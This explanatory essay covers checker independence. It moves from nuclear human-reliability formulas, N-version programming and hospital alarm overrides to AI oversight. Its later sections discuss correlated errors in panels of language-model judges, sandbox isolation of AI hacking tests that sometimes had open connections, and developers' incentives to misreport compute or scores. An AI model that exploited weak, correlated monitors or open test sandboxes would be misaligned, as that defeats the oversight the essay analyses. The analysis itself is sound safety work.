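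Let *N* be the fraction of errors that a checker would miss when working independently. The fraction missed at each level is then:

```
No dependence:         N
Low dependence:        (1 + 19N) / 20
Moderate dependence:   (1 + 6N) / 7
High dependence:       (1 + N) / 2
Complete dependence:   1
```

Low dependence raises the miss rate a twentieth of the way from *N* to 1, moderate dependence a seventh and high dependence half. If staff make 10,000 entries and get 1 per cent of them wrong, there are 100 errors to catch. The table shows how many of these an ordinary checker would miss, and how many would be missed by one who is ten times as careful.

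| Dependence | Errors left if *N* is 0.1 | Errors left if *N* is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 |
| Low | 15 | 6 |
| Moderate | 23 | 15 |
| High | 55 | 51 |
| Complete | 100 | 100 |

The extra care removes nine of the ten remaining errors when there is no dependence, but only about four of 55 when dependence is high. Adding people is also a poor substitute for independence. If a third person checks after the second, again with high dependence and an *N* of 0.1, about 30 errors remain (100 × 0.55 × 0.55), three times as many as one independent checker would leave.

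Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with a tax return. If a person adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again in the same way, dependence is high. Adding from the bottom up the second time reduces it to low, but not to zero, because a 3 that looks like an 8 can mislead the person both times. If the person waits a day and starts again without the earlier working, the arithmetic is practically independent, but they will probably still misread an ambiguous instruction on the form in the same way.

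The evidence behind the formulas is weak, because Swain and Guttmann did not fit them to measurements of people checking each other. They first tried placing the three middle levels at about 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the way to complete dependence, but rejected this because the step from none to low seemed too large. They then chose points that gave believable results for nuclear plants and called them "interim values". An analyst also has to judge which level applies, and in the example above, choosing high instead of low raises the result from 15 errors to 55.

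The handbook considers only positive dependence, in which one error makes another more likely. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, compared this approach with the full range of probabilistic dependence, which includes negative dependence, in which an error makes the next one less likely. For example, a checker who has just found one mistake may look harder for others. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has since developed a model based on how a first failure changes the conditions for later actions. Older models were based on common features such as shared staff or location. The formulas are therefore better for showing why dependence matters than for predicting how many errors a particular check will miss.

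### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Dependence is easier to measure in programs than in people, because researchers can run many programs on the same inputs. In N-version programming, several people or teams work separately, and each writes a program for the same task. The programs run in parallel, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. Engineers who calculated the benefit often assumed that the programs would fail independently.

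*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 programs written from one specification by students at two American universities. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random cases and compared its results with those of a well-tested reference program.

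Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99 per cent of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more should have failed together on about 127 tests, but they did so on 1,255. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others, when testing whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could be 180. In the researchers' preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared at both universities, so the students could not simply have learned the same bad habits from one teacher.

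Using separate programs still reduced failures. The average program failed about 700 times in a million tests. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* puts the average failure rate for a group of three at about 40 in a million, roughly 17 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 1 in a million.

In the published counts, when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same test about 1.8 per cent of the time. Under the handbook's "low" dependence, this would be about 5 per cent. Dependence weaker than "low" was therefore enough to make a three-program vote fail about 40 times as often as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

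### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA professor who promoted N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the result on poor development methods. The reply quotes their objections that the programs were too small, the 200 acceptance tests too few and the students' working methods too casual. In the critics' own study, six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and the researchers found only one identical pair among them.

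Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that published failure rates. They also pointed out that the six-language study had not tested whether failures were independent. Counting identical faults does not test this, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same difficult input. The UCLA teams had also worked from a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, which left them less room to write different programs.

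The reply also cites a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities. That study used a development method close to the six-language study's, and one of the critics took part in it, but it also found that failures were not independent. This makes it hard to dismiss the 1986 result as a product of careless students.

The critics could still be right that better methods would reduce shared faults, since neither side had compared development methods in a controlled experiment. However, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from their analysis of the faults that minor changes in the development environment would make little difference.

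Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers should not calculate the reliability of N-version programming as if failures were independent, but they did not conclude that the technique was useless. Testing cannot prove independence for the most critical systems, as Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. American regulators expect critical airliner systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, and observing a single system for that long would take about 114,000 years.

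### People who expect someone else to check

Social loafing, which may have weakened the nurses' double checks, can also affect people who monitor machines. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* describes an experiment in which some participants monitored an automated system alone, while others learned that a crewmate was monitoring it in parallel. Those with a crewmate cross-checked the automation significantly less and were more likely to miss unexpected failures.

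The researchers told another group that they would track each person's performance and report it back afterwards, which reduced the effect. A workplace could do something similar by recording each checker's result separately instead of under a shared signature, so that a missed error can be traced to the person who missed it. The participants were monitoring a machine, though, so the effect may differ in size for people who check a dose or a typed constant.

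The benefit of a second checker can disappear if each person relaxes because the other is there. Suppose two people work independently and each misses 10 per cent of errors. Only 1 per cent of errors will get past both. If each pays less attention because of the other and misses 30 per cent, 9 per cent will get past both, which is hardly better than one attentive person working alone.

The person who does the original work can also rely too much on later checks, as the first officer of flight 407 did. Supervisors may assume that someone has carried out an instruction. Swain and Guttmann estimated, from judgement rather than measurement, that when an operator forgets an instruction to reopen a valve, the supervisor who gave it will wrongly believe the valve is open 90 per cent of the time.

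### AI models as second checkers

AI models have made a second program or a second opinion much cheaper. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many AI-written versions of the same program. Developers also use panels of language models to judge other models' answers. A large panel may add little if its judges make the same errors.

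*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes (2026)* measured this for a panel of nine models. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always make errors together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

```
Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)
                = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)
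                = 2.18
```

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes (1 ÷ 0.391).

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5 per cent of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges shared a bias towards the label "contradiction", which accounted for 51 per cent of the mistakes on those items but was the correct label for only 16.5 per cent of all items. A unanimous vote was therefore much weaker evidence than it appeared.

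Choosing models from different companies helps, but may not be enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* found that errors were more strongly correlated between models that shared a developer or a base architecture. The correlation was also higher between more accurate models, so the two best checkers may be especially likely to make the same mistakes. The questions could explain part of this, because one wrong answer may be closer to the truth than the others, and better models may tend to choose it when they are wrong.

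A different kind of AI system may also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative for marking work against set criteria. Both kinds made many of the same errors, and using each vendor's more advanced model did not remove the correlation. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading or conventions unstated in the criteria. Where the human markers disagreed, some of the apparent errors may also have been reasonable judgements.

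None of these studies tested models on checking doses, weights or engineering constants, so they do not give an error rate for that work. They are still a good reason not to treat agreement between several models as independent confirmation. When the correct value is on record, ordinary software can check the entered value against it without these biases.

Hiding the first answer seems to help models as well as people, since fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged the evidence better than the original had.

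### Ranking the ways to separate a check

No study has compared all the ways of making a check independent. The cases and experiments suggest this order, from most to least useful:

1. Use a separate source. Weighing a patient again or testing a machine's internet connection can expose a slip, an outdated document or a misunderstanding between organisations. A mistake in a formula can survive if the checker puts the new value through the same calculation.
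2. Use a separate method. In Edinburgh, dividing the dose between the beams at the start would probably have exposed the missing step. Another method can also reveal a modelling mistake, but only if the two methods should agree closely, unlike the alternative ways of calculating METR's time horizons.
3. Use a separate tool. A different program can reveal a fault in the software or its stored data. It will not reveal a wrong input that both programs receive, and Knight and Leveson's experiment shows that separately written programs can share faults.
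4. Use a separate person. A colleague who has not seen the answer is well placed to catch a slip, but may share a misunderstanding, as the second radiographer in Edinburgh did. Swain and Guttmann expected dependence to increase when people have similar training, status and responsibilities, so a checker from another background may be a better choice.
5. Check at a separate time. A break helps people forget their earlier arithmetic, but it does not correct a bad source or a mistaken belief.

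How the methods rank depends on the error. Someone working alone who may have added a column wrongly could do better to wait a day before adding it again than to add it immediately in another direction. Swain and Guttmann's tax example gives no dependence for the delayed check and low dependence for the immediate one. Neither method would help with a wrong entry on a load sheet.

A pattern of errors sometimes reveals a fault in a shared tool. Swain and Guttmann describe a technician who sets up test equipment incorrectly and then uses it to calibrate three instruments, each of which appears to need adjustment. They estimated that the technician would become suspicious by the second instrument 90 per cent of the time if the adjustments were small, and 99.9 per cent of the time if they were large. These figures are also judgements. With only one instrument, the technician would have had much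 less reason to suspect the equipment.

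## What checking costs and when it pays

Using separate sources, methods and people makes a check more likely to work but also more expensive. Staff time is the most visible cost, at about A$2.7 million a year for the required double checks at the Sydney children's hospital. Delay can also do harm, for instance when a staged release postpones protection against new attacks.

An organisation that uses a second program has to buy it, maintain it and train staff to use it, and may also have to prove that it works. The Safety-Critical Systems Club advises that where software checks data for a safety property, developers should build that software to the level of assurance the hazard requires. An outside checker may also need information that a company wants to keep secret, such as a model's parameter count. The company gives up that secrecy even if the checker finds nothing wrong.

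### How often staff override alarms

False alarms take time to resolve, and frequent alarms make people pay less attention to later ones. Some of the best figures come from hospital infusion pumps. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020.

| Type of alarm | Alarms per 100 infusions | Share overridden |
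|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Override not possible |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% |
| Large change from the current rate | 20.3 | 97.8% |

In about 3 of every 100 infusions, the researchers counted an alarm as leading to a new setting, and 68 per cent of these alarms were hard-limit alarms. The count may be too high, because nurses can also respond to a hard limit by leaving the dose-checking software. The researchers also could not tell from the data whether the original settings would have harmed anyone. All of them worked for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

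Overriding an alarm is often the right decision. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of alarms in prescribing software. Doctors overrode between 82 and 96.8 per cent of dose alarms, and reviewers judged between 43.9 and 88.8 per cent of those overrides appropriate. Not all of the appropriately overridden alarms were false, since some may have prompted doctors to monitor the patient more closely.

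An intensive care study by Wong and colleagues is at the favourable end of that range. Staff overrode 93 per cent of dose alarms, and 88.8 per cent of the overrides were appropriate. At those rates, staff would accept 70 of every 1,000 alarms and wrongly override about 104, so they dismissed more alarms that mattered than they accepted. All five of the review's studies that looked at harm found more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

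*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* points out that doctors can get into the habit of overriding alarms and miss the ones that could prevent harm. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two medical centres where the override rate for allergy alarms rose from 83.3 per cent in 2004 to 87.6 per cent in 2013. It also warns that too many alarms of one type can make doctors less responsive to other types.

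Hospitals can reduce false alarms without removing the limits that matter most. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* covers more than 370,000 infusions for newborns and infants. Staff overrode 79 per cent of alarms at the soft maximum, but hard limits stopped 160 attempts to exceed the maximum dose, some by 7 to 29 times. Most of the alarms came from 17 per cent of infusions, so a hospital could start by reviewing the limits for the drugs in those infusions.

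A hospital can also test its limits before using them. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes a test in which researchers programmed pumps for two imaginary babies, weighing 1 and 3.5 kilograms, with correct rates and with rates 2, 5 and 10 times too high. Such a test shows which errors the limits would catch and whether ordinary doses would set off alarms.

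### A rule for deciding

A check pays when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

```
p × d × L  >  c + f × a
```

- *p* is the chance that a value is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that the check catches a wrong value and someone corrects it.
- *L* is the average loss from an error that nobody catches.
- *c* is the cost of making the check once.
- *f* is the number of false alarms per check.
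- *a* is the cost of resolving a false alarm.

Suppose a hospital is choosing how to check the pump settings for a high-risk drug. The figures in this table are illustrative and assume staff time costs a little under £1 a minute.

| | Automatic dose limit | Second nurse working independently |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error, *p* | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of catching it, *d* | 50% | 80% |
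| Average loss, *L* | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Cost of the check, *c* | £0.01 | £5 |
| False-alarm rate, *f* | 2% | 1% |
| Cost of a false alarm, *a* | £1 | £3 |
| **Expected benefit** | **£5.00** | **£8.00** |
| **Expected cost** | **£0.03** | **£5.03** |

Either check would be worth its cost on its own. But if the hospital already has the automatic limit, it removes half the errors before the second nurse starts. The nurse's check then has an expected benefit of £4.00, which is less than it costs.

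ISMP gives an example of how checks can repeat one step and miss another. The prescriber, the records system, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists might each calculate a cancer patient's body surface area, which determines the dose, while nobody verifies that the drug is due on that day of the treatment. Replacing one of the repeat calculations with a check of the treatment day would take little extra effort and probably catch more errors.

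The 50 per cent detection rate may be far too high for a simple limit. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites a hospital survey in which Husch and colleagues found 37 wrong infusion rates and 14 wrong drugs. They estimated that smart pumps without a link to other hospital systems would have prevented only one of these 51 errors, or about 2 per cent. If the limit caught 2 per cent of errors, its expected benefit would fall to £0.20, which is still more than its cost of £0.03. The second nurse's check would again be worth making, because the limit would miss almost all the errors.

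### How dependence and overrides reduce the benefit

The second nurse's 80 per cent detection rate assumes no dependence on the first. Swain and Guttmann's formulas reduce it as follows.

| Dependence | Chance of catching an error | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | £8.00 |
| Low | 76% | £7.60 |
| Moderate | 69% | £6.86 |
| High | 40% | £4.00 |
| Complete | 0% | £0 |

The check costs £5.03, so it pays for itself at moderate dependence but not at high dependence. A nurse who has already heard the answer may take nearly as long to do the check as one who hasn't, so the hospital could spend nearly the same money on a check worth half as much.

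Frequent alarms can have a larger effect. Overall, staff overrode 96.4 per cent of the alarms that Souza and colleagues' pumps allowed them to override. If nurses overrode the automatic alarms at that rate, whether or not the alarm was right, the limit's detection rate would fall from 50 to 1.8 per cent and its expected benefit from £5.00 to £0.18. The limit might still pay for itself, because overriding an alarm with a button press takes only seconds. But the rule leaves out the harm to other checks if staff start ignoring their alarms too. Someone adding an alarm should therefore estimate its effect on all the alarms that the same people have to answer.

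### Rare errors with very large losses

The rule is least reliable when an error is very unlikely but could be catastrophic. Suppose an uncaught error would cost £1 billion, and a £200 check has a 50 per cent chance of catching it.

| Chance of an error | Expected benefit | Does the check pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | £5,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 1 million | £500 | Yes |
| 1 in 10 million | £50 | No |

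Checking pays if the chance of an error in an entry is above 1 in 2.5 million. Even 3 million entries without an error would show only that the chance is below 1 in a million, at 95 per cent confidence. Few organisations have that many comparable entries, and conditions would change while they collected them.

The detection rate is also uncertain, because researchers usually measure it on common errors. A second person who catches most typing errors might never catch a rare misunderstanding. The estimated loss depends on who makes the estimate, since a company may leave out harm to people outside it, which makes a check look less worthwhile than it is for society as a whole.

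A very large *L* can also justify almost any check, including one that takes staff away from more useful work. A safer approach is to calculate the break-even chance and ask whether there is good evidence that the real chance is lower. If there isn't, an organisation should still make the checks that take little staff time and compare the longer ones with other uses of the same staff.

### How standards match checks to consequences

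Aviation standards deal with this problem by grading data according to the harm a wrong value could do. *ICAO Data Quality Requirements* (Sempeles, 2018), a presentation for the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists the three grades set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency.

| Grade | Chance that corrupted data would put a flight at severe risk | Integrity level |
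|---|---|---|
| Routine | Very low | 1 in 1,000 |
| Essential | Low | 1 in 100,000 |
| Critical | High | 1 in 100 million |

The integrity level is the acceptable rate of corruption. For routine data, procedures must avoid corruption during processing. For essential data, such as the position of an obstacle in the take-off flight path, procedures must ensure that corruption does not occur at any stage, with extra processes where needed. For critical data, organisations must also analyse the whole system for possible faults and fully guard against their effects.

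Integrity in this sense means that nobody has lost or altered a value since it was first recorded, so a surveyor's mistake could pass through the whole system without any loss of integrity. EUROCONTROL (2018), the European air traffic organisation, addresses this gap in a voluntary specification written to support an EU regulation. The specification requires organisations to evaluate the accuracy of critical positions directly, by a method independent of the original survey, but allows indirect estimates where this is impossible.

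It is hard to demonstrate a corruption rate of 1 in 100 million by counting errors, because that would take about 300 million items with no errors. EUROCONTROL therefore specifies how organisations should work instead of asking them to measure the rate. Some tasks must be checked by a qualified colleague in the same department, and others by someone from a separate department. For example, a separate department has to validate the methods that protect critical data in transmission, but a colleague can validate them for essential data.

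EUROCONTROL also takes account of other safeguards. A procedure for processing critical data needs the strictest assurance if nothing else would detect its errors. The required assurance can drop one level if there is one independent way of detecting them, and two levels if there are at least two. Similarly, the automatic limit in the hospital example made the second nurse's check less valuable.

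The Safety-Critical Systems Club's assurance levels run from 0 to 4 and combine the severity of harm with a judgement of likelihood.

| Worst harm to people | High likelihood | Medium likelihood | Low likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury to one or two people | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One serious injury or several minor ones | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A few serious injuries or many minor ones | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| One death or a number of serious injuries | 4 | 3 | 2 |
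| Several deaths | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Assessors judge likelihood from three factors rather than from a measured failure rate: how directly an error could cause an accident, how much the system relies on the data, and how easily people could prevent, detect or correct the error. They use the lowest likelihood that any of these gives. The club acknowledges that this may seem odd, but it lets assessors count a safeguard only if it is in place and relevant to the error.

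That condition matters for a pump like the one in Edmonton, where a wrong setting could kill a patient. If other people do some checking, the likelihood might be medium and the level 3, and the club recommends an independent check at that level. A hard dose limit might reduce the likelihood to low and the level to 2, where the club does not recommend one. That reduction would be justified for a dose 24 times too high, but not for a dangerous dose that the limit allows. The club recommends reasonableness checks, which are usually cheaper, from level 1.

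EUROCONTROL is stricter about hand-entered data, requiring a colleague to verify them independently even when they are routine. The difference may make sense because many flights can use one published position, whereas a nurse's pump setting affects one patient. A single check then takes little effort compared with the total loss it could prevent.

### Grading an AI developer's inputs

An AI developer could use the same three grades. The table is a proposal based on the aviation scale, not an existing standard, and it grades each input by its most serious common use.

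| Input | Grade | What a program can check | What needs another party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of a hacking test | Critical | Whether the machine can reach outside servers, and whether invented names belong to real websites | Confirming the contractor's results and stopping the test if necessary |
| Scoring settings for a safety decision | Essential | Whether the settings match the published method | Judging whether the method is sound and recalculating the score with separate software |
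| Serving parameters for a public model | Essential | Whether live settings match the approved copy, and whether test answers match a reference | Approving changes to instructions and safeguards |
| Training compute near a legal threshold | Essential | Whether two estimates agree within a factor of about 1.9 | Deciding which work counts and confirming the chip-hours |

A setting's grade should depend on how it is used. A spelling test run on an isolated machine needs much less protection than a hacking test, because a model taking a spelling test would be unlikely to attack anything if the connection were open. Scoring settings for an informal comparison could be routine, and so could a serving parameter that would make answers slightly worse if it were wrong. A parameter that would turn off a safeguard against serious misuse if it were wrong could be critical.

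Under the rule, testing isolation is fairly clearly worthwhile despite the uncertainty. Suppose, again for illustration, that testing the connection for each new test design costs £50, has a 90 per cent chance of finding a fault, and prevents an average loss of £1 million. Testing then pays if more than about 1 design in 18,000 has an open connection. Anthropic's July review found at least three such designs among 141,006 runs. The real rate would be below break-even only if those runs used more than 54,000 designs, which would mean fewer than three runs per design on average. An automatic test that costs pennies could reasonably be done before every run.

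Serving parameters change often, so requiring a second person for every change could be slow. A developer could let a program approve small changes within tested limits and require a second person to approve changes to system prompts and safety filters. Staged release also reduces the loss from a faulty setting.

A program can compare two compute estimates at almost no cost, so a company could do this for every model. An outside reviewer would be most useful when the estimates disagree, or when the reported figure is close enough to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for the Commission's 30 per cent margin to matter. A company far below the threshold could be wrong by a large factor without avoiding any of the extra duties for systemic risk.

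Whether a check needs another party also depends on who gains from the error. A nurse has nothing to gain from a wrong pump setting, but a company may benefit from a low compute estimate or a high test score. A colleague who independently repeats the work from the company's records can catch an honest mistake, but might share the company's interest in the answer. An outsider needs evidence that the company did not produce, such as a cloud provider's record of chip-hours.
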